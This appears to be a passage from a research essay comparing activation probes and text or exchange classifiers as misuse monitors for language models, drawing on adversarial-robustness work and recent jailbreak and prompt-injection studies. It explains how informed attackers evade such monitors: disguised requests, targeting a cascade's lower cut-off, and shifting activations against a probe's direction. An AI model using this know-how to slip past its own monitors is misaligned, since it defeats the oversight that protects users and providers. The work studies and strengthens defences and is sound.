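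Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the narratives, the study's "adaptive red teaming" set, in a single attempt each, and every monitor faced the same ones. Another model checked that the rewritten request still drew an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The researchers had begun with a more adaptive method, in which the attacking model made ten attempts and learned after each one whether the monitor had flagged it and whether the answer was harmful. They compared it with ten fresh first attempts. If a share p of first attempts on a request succeeds, the chance of at least one success in T independent attempts is

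1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

For a request with p = 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The method with feedback did no better than this benchmark, so the researchers dropped it. Its failure probably reflects a weak search more than the monitors' ability to withstand adaptation. But automatically improving the attacking model's instructions raised its success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little to reduce the success of truly adaptive attacks.

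They also combined the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, which uses the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Flash. To set the two cut-offs, the researchers start by sending everything to Flash. They then move cases to the probe, starting from the lowest and highest scores, and at each step choose the move that adds the least error per call to Flash avoided. The error can fall at first because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

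The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges for the two errors overlap widely, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower cut-off is the obvious target for an attacker, because a request that scores below it never reaches Flash. The study includes no attack aimed at this cut-off.

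Anthropic's 2026 study, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, did compare activation probes and text classifiers at the same false-positive rate, using about 7,000 whole exchanges from red-teamers. A probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let fewer attacks through than the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Neither this result nor Google's shows that text classifiers generally do better on a fixed set of attacks, so the case for a separate one rests on the independence argument and the value of reading the answer itself.

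### Answers that need their questions

An attacker can change his prompt as much as he likes, but the answer must still tell him what he wants to know, and an output classifier reads that answer. The classifier also never reads his prompt, so he can influence it only through what the guarded model writes.

The reply "Yes, the second one" may be harmless or harmful depending on the question. An output classifier computes a score f(y) from the answer y alone, so it must give that reply the same score after every question. It therefore either flags the harmless conversations or misses the harmful ones. More training can't fix this, because the text it reads doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases. An exchange classifier computes f(x, y) from both the question x and the answer, so it can give the same reply different scores after different questions.

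Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation. Some prompts looked harmless because they scattered the request in pieces for the model to put together, and some answers looked harmless without the prompt. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, and dropped the output classifier for simplicity. This required no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

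The new arrangement used 50% more computation because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now also read the answers, which a smaller model had read before. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, though some of that improvement may be due to the larger model rather than the added context.

In principle, an exchange classifier has the information it needs to undo a disguise. If the guarded model can understand a coded request and reply in the same code, the key must be in the exchange or in general knowledge, where an equally capable reader could also find it. But running an equally capable reader on every exchange could double the provider's costs, so in practice the classifier is smaller. Attackers can then look for disguises that the guarded model follows and the classifier doesn't. Reading the prompt also exposes the classifier to the attacker's words.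 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that a provider could keep an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier as a further defence.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise gives the guarded model extra work, so it answers less well. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. These raw scores understate the loss, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 49% under the second.

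The loss of accuracy matters more when an attacker needs several correct answers. Suppose he needs five, each as hard as a GPQA question, and the errors are independent. He would get all five right 22% of the time without a disguise, but only 3% of the time under the milder attack and 0.4% under the stronger one. Real errors are rarely independent, and an expert could spot and correct some of them. A novice would be hurt most because he can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

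These figures do not cover the disguises that exchange classifiers are meant to catch. Both attacks disguised the answer in ways that a reader could undo without seeing the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not measure whether a disguise that depends on the prompt would reduce the model's accuracy by more or by less. They also give no comparable figure for attacks designed to evade a probe, so their results can't show which kind of monitor forces the attacker to give up more of the model's ability.

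## The case that no fixed detector holds against an attacker who knows it

Most of the comparisons so far used attacks that weren't designed to fool the monitor being tested. Researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of how machine-learning models behave under deliberate attack, give such comparisons little weight. They argue that a monitor is itself a trained model, so some inputs will fool it, and an attacker who knows the monitor can search for those inputs.

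This position grew out of work on images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers had little success building classifiers that label such images correctly, so many tried to detect and reject them instead, which looked easier.

### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors on two standard image collections, handwritten digits and small colour pictures. They considered an attacker who did not know that a detector existed, one who knew its design and training but not its weights, and one who knew everything. For each attacker, they measured how often the attack succeeded and how much it had to change the image.

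Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors got past all ten. Five gave no added protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and the other two helped more, but only on simple images.

Some of these detectors read hidden layers, as activation monitors do. The one most like a linear probe was a chain of linear classifiers, each reading a compressed form of one layer's activations. Its designers reported that the first classifier in the chain caught 80% of altered images with no false alarms. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, that classifier caught 62% of altered digits and flagged 37% of normal ones.

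Another detector was a small neural network attached to an early layer of the image classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of stronger ones, with a false-positive rate of 28%. An attacker with full knowledge defeated it completely. An attacker who had the image classifier's weights but only a surrogate for the detector succeeded 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes to the image.

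The study also allows a rough comparison between reading activations and reading the input. On colour images, a detector attached to a hidden layer forced the attacker to make changes 34% larger than with no detector. For two detectors that learned from the images themselves, the increase was below 5%. Reading activations made the attack harder, but people still could not see the changes, so the extra difficulty gave no practical protection.

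The most successful detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the label stayed the same. It forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on the colour pictures, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

### What a test has to include

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has settled every detail of the defence. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker may adapt again. The paper also recommends scoring a defence against whichever attack works best on each input, instead of the single attack that works best on average.

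The choice of score can make a large difference. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests under one disguise and 80% under another. If it misses different requests each time, an attacker who can try both disguises gets 40% of his requests through:

lowest average over disguises = 80% caught

average of the worst case for each request = 60% caught

Most of the probe and text classifier studies described earlier report something closer to the 80% figure. They give an average for each type of attack, but a real attacker can choose the type that suits his request.

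In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) drew guidelines from the field's experience. They ask designers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography, where designers keep a key secret but treat the method as public.

Carlini and colleagues also explain why a large test set can't replace an attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone looking for one may find it quickly. They therefore consider tests without adaptation necessary, but of "very limited utility".

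The guidelines also limit critics, who can count an attack as breaking a defence only if it stays within the conditions under which the designers claimed protection. If a provider claims that a probe works while its weights stay secret, a successful attack by someone who was given the weights does not refute that claim, but one by someone who knew only the published design does.

Adaptive tests soon became normal, but many were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had tried their own adaptive attacks, and all claimed protection against an attacker with full access. The researchers at least partly defeated every defence using already well-known techniques. Their attack cut one detector's detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

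One group of designers trained their detectors on attacks built to be as strong as possible, and these detectors kept some of their accuracy. With a false-positive rate of 5%, one version's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, and another's from 30% to 11%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that designers usually overestimate how well a detector will hold up, often by a great deal, but not the stronger claim that every known detector is useless.

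Tramèr and colleagues also give a reason to treat attackers with full knowledge of a detector separately from those with partial knowledge. They judge that even the best attacks built on a surrogate usually succeed less than half the time, partly because networks trained from different starting points can develop very different internal representations. That rate is lower than the 84% and 98% found in 2017, and it suggests that a surrogate for a secret activation monitor could differ too much from the real one to be of much use to an attacker.

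### Why detection is hardly easier than classification

All these detectors were built in the hope that a model could notice tampering even when it could not tell what the original image showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, though not necessarily an efficient one.

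The proof needs a measure of distance between images, such as the largest change to any pixel. The detector in the proof gives each image a label or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε around an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

Now suppose that an attacker changes x into x̂, moving it by at most ε/2, and we want a classifier that always gives a label. We can build one from the detector:

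1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label. It must be correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. The search always finds something, because x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
4. Use the label of the accepted image, x′. The distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label is correct.

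The distance halves because the search has to include the original image x and stay within ε of it, where the detector gives no wrong labels. Suppose the images lie on a line with x at 0, ε is 8, and the search extends 4 in each direction. If the attacker moves the image from x to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, which includes x and stays within ε. If he moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9, which leaves out x and includes points beyond 8, where the detector may be wrong.

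A robust detector at distance ε therefore yields a robust classifier at distance ε/2. Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because it would have to search far too many images. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr cites evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. He concludes that a claim to detect attacks at distance ε should surprise us about as much as a claim to classify correctly at distance ε/2.

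The proof also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image if the classifier labels a neighbour within ε/2 differently. This detector is robust at ε, though it may also reject some unaltered images.

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector, for example, was reported to be 75% accurate against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier that is 75% accurate against changes of size 1.45, but the best existing one was only 30% accurate. The proof does not rule out such claims, but it shows that the researchers were unknowingly claiming a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

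The agreement was much closer for defences with mathematically guaranteed performance. The best guaranteed detector in the comparison achieved 37% accuracy at one distance, and the best guaranteed classifier 39% at half that distance.

The theorem applies only indirectly to misuse monitors. It concerns a detector of tampering, for which rejecting an unaltered image is a mistake, whereas a misuse monitor should flag a harmful request even in plain words. A misuse monitor therefore already has the harder job of separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The theorem removes the hope of a shortcut in which a provider detects that a request is disguised without recognising what it asks for.

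### Defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also build such defences. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and ten were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material a model reads for its user. Published attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

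Four of the defences were filters that read text, and the researchers tested these only against prompt injection. Three were classifiers built on BERT, an early and comparatively small language model, and the fourth was Google's proprietary Model Armor. The automated attacker saw both the filter's decision and its confidence score, and had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 test cases. The table shows the results when the filters guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro.

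| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones, so the fixed test was misleading. With PIGuard in place, the model completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter. A stricter filter might have stopped more attacks, but these filters were already raising many false alarms.

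The attack's success also depended on the guarded model. With no filter, the same adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, a lower rate than against Gemini behind three of the four filters. With filters, the rate against GPT-5 Mini was 49% for PIGuard, 56% for Model Armor, 75% for PromptGuard and 81% for Protect AI. Protect AI's figures leave out some tasks that its filter made impossible, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

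People did better than the automated attack. The researchers ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also given to the automated attack, which succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a small text classifier to stop prompt injection. They are weaker evidence against the monitors that large providers use to prevent misuse, because none of the twelve defences was an activation monitor and the filters were much weaker than an exchange classifier built on a recent Claude model. The attacker also saw confidence scores, which a provider can keep hidden. The case against probes and large text classifiers rests on the general argument and on separate evidence.

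### How far the image results carry over

An attack on an image detector and a jailbreak have to meet different conditions. The image attacker needs an altered image x′ such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the label is wrong, and the detector is silent.

The jailbreaker needs a prompt p such that

the answer to p is useful enough, and the monitor is silent.

A jailbreaker doesn't have to stay close to a starting text. He can change the wording, language or whole setting of his request, so he has far more freedom than an attacker who may alter each pixel only slightly. Carlini and colleagues call the limit to small changes "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but they think a system that fails even under this limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

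The lack of a suitable distance between prompts also limits Tramèr's theorem. The proof that a detector yields a classifier would still work if distance were the number of letters changed. But a guarantee against prompts that differ by five letters would be of little use, since a complete paraphrase can make the same request and one added "not" can reverse it. A provider would want a distance based on meaning, but there is no agreed way to compute one. It would also have to obey the rule used in step 4, that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for less structured changes.

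A jailbreaker needs a useful answer, a constraint with no close parallel in image attacks. Malware is a better comparison, which Carlini and colleagues also mention. Someone who alters a malicious program to evade a detector can change it as much as he likes, as long as the program still works. Similarly, a disguise doesn't help a jailbreaker if the model misunderstands it or answers badly, as Claude Opus 4 did under the attacks that Anthropic measured.

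This restriction weakens the analogy most for monitors that read the answer. It matters less for monitors that read only the prompt, since many prompts can lead to the same answer. The restriction also means that results on prompt injection may exaggerate how easily a misuse attacker could get past an exchange classifier. A planted instruction can ask for something that would be innocent if the user had asked for it, so a filter may find nothing suspicious in the text, whereas detailed help with a weapon is harmful whoever asks for it.

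Knowing everything about a detector has also helped attackers more with images than with text. An image can change by tiny amounts, and attackers who had the weights could calculate a good change with little computation. Text changes by at least a word or a piece of a word, and a small change can have unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks calculated from a model's weights were still unreliable for text, and that skilled people often did better than automated methods. This difficulty gives providers some protection, but the protection could disappear as automated attackers improve.

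The analogy therefore supports the critics' standard of evidence better than any prediction about a particular monitor. Fixed tests misled designers in both fields, and nothing about text suggests that they would be more reliable for probes or exchange classifiers. Image experiments can't show how often an informed attacker would succeed against a good misuse monitor.

### What a monitor is worth without a guarantee

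A provider can accept all of this and still argue that a monitor is useful if it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They say that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks and are a useful but limited part of a defence. But in their own study they tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they do not regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of computers can beat it in a day.

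In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filters nevertheless raised the median number of attempts needed for a successful attack from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians exclude attacks that never succeeded, so they understate the effort, especially for PIGuard. Even so, a program can easily make thirty extra attempts.

The attempts could hurt the attacker much more if the provider acted on each flag. Suppose an attacker needs 46 attempts, 40 of them raise a flag, and the provider closes an account after five flags. The attacker loses eight accounts before he succeeds, and each one gives the provider examples to learn from. The attackers in the study faced no such penalty. A filter that is nearly worthless when it only blocks messages could therefore be a serious obstacle if the provider also investigates and bans the people who trigger it.

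An assessment of a detector should also include how much it disrupts harmless users. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of attempts, but it also prevented almost half of the work that the model would otherwise have completed. PromptGuard disrupted ordinary work very little, but it also did little to hinder the attacker.

Whether a monitor deters an attacker also depends on whether he can reuse a successful strategy. If he needs 1,000 attempts to get one answer, he may well be deterred. If those attempts give him a universal jailbreak that works on 100 questions, he has needed only ten attempts per answer. A provider that notices the attack can shorten the jailbreak's useful life by retraining the monitor. The argument that the effort required deters attackers is therefore strongest for a private monitor that its owner keeps updating, and weakest for a guard model that anyone can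 download and practise against without being observed.

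## What knowing the layer and direction changes

An attacker who wants to practise against a linear probe as freely as against a downloaded guard model needs the guarded model and the probe's layer, direction w and threshold. With these, he can calculate the probe's verdict on any prompt before sending it. The danger to the probe is smaller than the geometry alone suggests, although the geometry makes it look fatal.

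### How far the activation has to move

The numbers in this example are invented. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, the direction w has length 1 and the constant b is zero. A harmful request produces an activation h of length 100 with a score of 12, and the monitor flags any score above 4. Moving the activation 8 units against w gives

w · (h − 8w) = 12 − 8 = 4

and the monitor no longer flags it. The activation has hardly changed. Its length has fallen from 100 to 99.4, it has turned by less than 5 degrees, and everything at right angles to w is exactly as it was.

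An attacker who doesn't know w has to guess. In d dimensions, a random move of length L typically changes the score by about L/√d, because its length is spread over all the dimensions. With d = 4,096, a random move of 8 units typically changes the score by 8/64, or 0.125, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Even a random move as long as the activation would lower the score by 8 only about once in 7 million tries.

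But a user of a chat service can't change an activation directly; he can only choose the tokens from which the model computes it. There may be no prompt that produces exactly h − 8w, and changing one word alters the activation in many dimensions, both at that word and at later ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and a great many of them must score below 4. Nearly all of those are nonsense or concern something else, though, and the attacker needs one that still gets him the answer he wants.

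In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that attackers with access to a model's internals could cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while 90% of their jailbreaks still worked. Some probe designs were harder to evade, and evasion made the model worse at writing database code. An earlier version of the paper (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compared attackers who could feed the model arbitrary numbers in place of words, which a chat service doesn't allow, with attackers limited to real text. Those limited to text still lowered the recall of every probe, but they were less successful, and the researchers found no single piece of text that worked across many requests. If stronger searches don't find one either, an attacker using a chat service would have to create a new attack for each request.

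Whether evading the probe spoils the model's answer depends on how the model uses the direction w. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes between what a model's activations encode and what the model relies on. A model that screens job applications may encode an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. Similarly, training a probe finds a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but doesn't show whether the model uses that direction to write its answers. The worst case for the provider is a model that uses w only to decide whether to refuse, because a change along w that evades the probe then also weakens the refusal.

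### Worst-case security

These considerations fit into one definition. Let u(x) be the usefulness of the answer to prompt x, as a percentage of what an unguarded model would provide, and let q be the least that the attacker will accept. Let s(x) be the monitor's final score for the exchange. The monitor's worst-case security is then

S(q) = the lowest s(x) among all prompts x with u(x) ≥ q

and the monitor holds if S(q) is above its threshold. To see how this works, imagine that only four prompts exist, again with invented numbers:

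| Prompt | Usefulness of the answer | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 12 |
| Light disguise | 80% | 7 |
| Heavier disguise | 55% | 3 |
| Heaviest disguise | 20% | −2 |

With a threshold of 4, the monitor misses an attacker who will accept an answer half as good as the unguarded model's, because the heavier disguise scores 3. It catches an attacker who needs 75% of that quality, because the lowest score he can get is 7. Raising q, the quality the attacker requires, leaves him fewer prompts to choose from, so his lowest possible score, S(q), can't fall. Anthropic's rule that an answer counts as harmful if it meets half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer in effect sets q.

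A fair way to compare a probe with a text classifier is to set both to the same false-positive rate and find the most useful answer that gets past each. Their values of S can't be compared directly because their scores have different scales. In the example, the best answer that gets past the probe is 55% as good as the unguarded one. A text classifier that let through nothing better than 30% would be the safer monitor.

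Nobody can calculate S exactly, because that would require trying every prompt. A successful attack shows that S is at or below the score it reached, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search failed. S also doesn't account for effort, so experiments with informed attackers are most useful when they report how long the attack took as well as whether it worked.

The same definition applies to a text classifier with known weights, with its score C(x, y) replacing s(x). The attacker looks for the lowest score among the same useful exchanges. He still has to satisfy two networks instead of one, but Aremu and colleagues note that if the classifier always gives the same text the same verdict, any text that evades his copy will also evade the deployed one. The definition doesn't measure how much harder the second network makes his search.

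If the guarded model is closed, however, a leaked text classifier helps an attacker more than a leaked probe. Suppose a provider keeps its main model secret, but the weights of both monitors leak. The attacker can run the text classifier on its own and test any prompt against it. To use the probe, he has to multiply its direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, by activations he can't see, so he again has to rely on a surrogate. An attacker who knows the layer and direction can therefore compute the probe's output exactly if he also has the guarded model, but can use almost none of that knowledge if he doesn't.

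### What a more complicated monitor changes

A deployed monitor rarely uses just one direction at one layer. Adding directions makes evasion harder, but only slowly. If ten probes at the same layer had mutually perpendicular directions, and the attacker had to lower each score by 8, the shortest move would be 8 × √10, or about 25 units. It would take more than 150 such probes to force a move as long as the activation itself.

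How much it helps to read several layers depends on how the monitor combines them. If the monitor flags an exchange when any layer exceeds its own threshold, the attacker has to keep every layer's score below its threshold. Anthropic's probe instead joins all the layers into one vector and produces a single score, so the attacker can focus on whichever layer is easiest to change. For example, if three layers contribute 5, 4 and 3 to a total of 12, lowering the first contribution to −3 brings the total to 4. However, separate thresholds give harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm, so the provider has to set each one higher.

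Experiments by Bailey and colleagues suggest that monitoring more layers reduces the value of the attacker's answer more than it prevents evasion. In the database task, the model's code got worse with all four kinds of monitor as the attacker had to evade probes at more layers, but for three of the four, evasion did not become clearly harder. In a separate test, the researchers put 52 probes along the layers of an image classifier. Attacking only the classifier's final label left the early probes mostly correct, but attacking both the label and the probes reduced the accuracy of most probes to zero. A designer who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the early layers were safe.

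When a monitor reads activations during the answer, the attacker can influence them only indirectly, because he doesn't write the answer. He also has to keep the score down until he has what he wants. An answer of 640 tokens contains 40 windows of 16 tokens. If a disguise keeps each window below the threshold 99% of the time, and the windows are independent, the whole answer gets through 67% of the time, compared with 13% if the rate per window is 95%.

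These odds apply to an attacker who has to guess. An attacker who has copies of the model and the monitor can test disguises on them and send only one that has passed all 40 windows. He can still fail, because chat models normally choose their words partly at random and the real answer may differ from the one he got in testing. But if 30% of the answers to his prompt are useful and unflagged, five attempts give him an 83% chance of getting at least one.

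Nonlinear probes and pooling rules remove some of an attacker's shortcuts. A linear probe has a flat boundary, so the shortest path across it is always directly opposite to w, and the same shift can work for every request. A probe that uses a small neural network has a curved boundary, so the shortest path depends on where the activation starts. Pooling by the highest-scoring window stops an attacker from diluting a harmful passage with harmless text.

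None of this hides the monitor from an attacker who has its weights. However many layers, windows and curves it contains, the monitor is a fixed calculation that turns an exchange into a score, and the attacker can run it as well as the provider can. A better design may raise the score of the lowest-scoring useful answer or make that answer harder to find, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

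### Tests against informed attackers

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) seemed to answer this, but its figures are not evidence for or against probes. In November 2026 Mitra, an independent researcher, added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper, published that June, compared defences that use activations across seven open models. One defence was a probe that reads the first few tokens of the answer. In the original results, the probe caught 65% of the attacks that took account of it on a Llama model, and 30% of those attacks succeeded. On a Mistral model it didn't fire at all.

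The note doesn't undermine the paper's theoretical argument, which concerns any defence that compares the activation at one layer with a region of harmless activations and acts only when the activation falls outside it. Such a defence can't detect an attack whose activations lie inside the region, and checking again at every token doesn't help if they stay there. This is true almost by definition. The argument also covers a linear probe, whose harmless region is every activation that scores below the threshold. But it doesn't establish that a model can give a useful answer while its activations stay inside the region, and the security of a known probe depends on whether it can.

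A study of image generation gives a more encouraging result, though with a very different kind of monitor. The type of generator tested starts with random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed version of the picture. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small network (the probe) to estimate from the unfinished picture whether the finished one would be violent, sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Another part of their system then steered the picture away from such content. They tested the probe against attackers who could alter the compressed picture directly, by a limited amount.

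| What the attacker takes into account | AUROC | Unsuitable cases missed | Unsuitable final images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% | Not given |
| The image only | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| The image and the probe | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
| The whole safety system | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

The strongest attack quadrupled the probe's misses, though its performance did not collapse and Han and Lee call it robust. They do not report a false-positive rate alongside the misses. The probe was also trained to imitate two existing image checkers, so an attack that fooled those checkers as well as the probe would probably not count as a miss.

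This test was harder for the defender than protecting a language model in one way, because the attackers could change the generator's internal numbers and a chat user can't. It was easier in two other ways. The attackers had to keep their changes small, while a jailbreaker can rewrite a request completely. The probe also used an estimate of the finished picture, so an attacker who made that estimate look harmless would often have made the picture harmless too. A probe halfway through a language model uses activations much further from the final text, so a harmless-looking activation can more easily lead to a harmful answer. The result therefore supports monitoring close to the output more than it supports the usual language-model probe.

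### Training the model to stay readable

A provider can still change the model after attackers learn how its monitor works. In the geometrical example, the provider would try to make moving an activation 8 units against w ruin the harmful answer. The attacker could still get below the threshold, but he would lose the answer he wanted.

One way to attempt this is to include the probe's score in the model's training, but that can have the opposite effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from Zurich and Tübingen, took two small open models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower a probe's score on their own answers. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations soon moved to the harmless side of its boundary while the answers remained harmful, both with a single linear probe and with a group of 16 nonlinear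 ones. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the answers became much less harmful, with little loss of general ability. A newly trained probe could then separate harmful from harmless text about as well as a probe on the original model.

The failure of the fixed probes is evidence that a harmful answer doesn't require one particular direction. However, these networks learned to produce such answers another way through changes to their weights, which a user can't make.

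Other studies also found that a new probe usually works where the old one has failed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that retrained probes consistently regained high accuracy after such training, but it tested only toxic language and a model with 1 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues worked with images and with language models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in most settings a refitted linear probe could again detect the concept they had trained against. They describe three ways the original probe can fail: the concept can shift to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect.

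Whether a probe stays reliable also depends on how training uses it. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, the original probe stayed largely reliable when its score served only as a reward for better answers. In one experiment, it became much less reliable when training could also adjust the model's weights directly to lower the score of an answer already written.

The same team repeated the experiment on harmful answers, this time taking the reward from a direction in a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of general ability, this produced less harmful answers than the continuously updated probes did and left the trained model easier to monitor, probably because the frozen copy has its own weights. The model in training can affect the copy's activations only by writing different text, so the copy behaves like a separate text classifier with a probe inside. This gives some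 support to the argument for separate weights, though the pressure on the monitor came from training and not from a user.

That distinction limits what we can conclude about attacks from any of these studies. They show that a provider can use a probe in training without making the model unreadable, provided that it fits a new probe afterwards. But a user attacks the finished model, and the provider can't refit the probe during the attack. If the user also learns the new probe's direction, he regains the advantage he had against the old one, so the benefit of refitting depends partly on keeping the new direction secret.

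Bailey and colleagues tested a trained model against an attacker who knew the probe. They kept a linear probe fixed, repeatedly searched for inputs that evaded it, and adjusted the model's weights until the probe flagged those inputs. Before this training, their attack took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, jailbroke the model 95% of the time, and reduced the probe's recall to zero at a false-positive rate of 1%. After the training, the attack took about 10 hours and jailbroke the model only 35% of the time, but recall still fell to zero.

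The training multiplied the attacker's computing time by about 60 and prevented well over half of his successes, but it did not make the probe better at detecting the remaining attacks. He could feed the model numbers instead of words, so the test was harsher than anything a chat user could attempt. But the result of his ten-hour search also worked on new requests, so he had to run it only once.

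## Whether a secret part of the monitor helps

The attacker in that last experiment had a copy of the probe, which a provider will try to prevent. Carlini and colleagues borrowed the rule of relying on a secret key rather than a secret method from cryptography. It dates to 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that its users should be able to change the key at will. Too many people know how a system works for its design to stay secret for long, and replacing the design is slow and expensive.

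Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a misuse monitor means assuming that the attacker knows its design, the layer it reads and how it was trained, and then asking what secret, or key, he still lacks. A good key would be random, so that he couldn't work it out from what he knows, and easy to replace if it leaked.

Even a good secret key protects a monitor less than it protects an encrypted message. An attacker who guesses a probe's direction slightly wrong still gets almost the right scores, whereas a cipher key that is wrong by one bit produces gibberish. Some attacks also get past a monitor by luck, because every monitor makes mistakes, while nobody can read a well-encrypted message without the key. Keeping part of the monitor secret can make its mistakes harder to find, but it can't remove them.

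### What an attacker can rebuild

A guard model that anyone can download has no secret key. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such models from six developers. If a provider deploys one of them unchanged, its only secret is which one it chose, and an attacker can test attacks against all ten beforehand. A choice among ten gives just over three bits of secrecy, while modern ciphers use keys of 128 bits or more.

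An attacker who has the model and labelled examples like the provider's can repeat the training that produced an unpublished probe direction. The direction resembles a key in that it is a list of thousands of numbers, but training derives those numbers from the model and the examples instead of picking them at random.

The attacker's direction may look quite different from the provider's. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* compares ten probes for toxic language in one small model, each trained on its own 500 examples. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Pairs of these probes had an average cosine of only 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. That is still far closer than chance, since unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size.

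Probes at such wide angles can still give nearly identical scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and studied how well each probe worked on the other kinds. The ordinary cosine between two directions explained 56% of the variation in performance. A cosine that takes account of how much the activations actually vary explained 98%:

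weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

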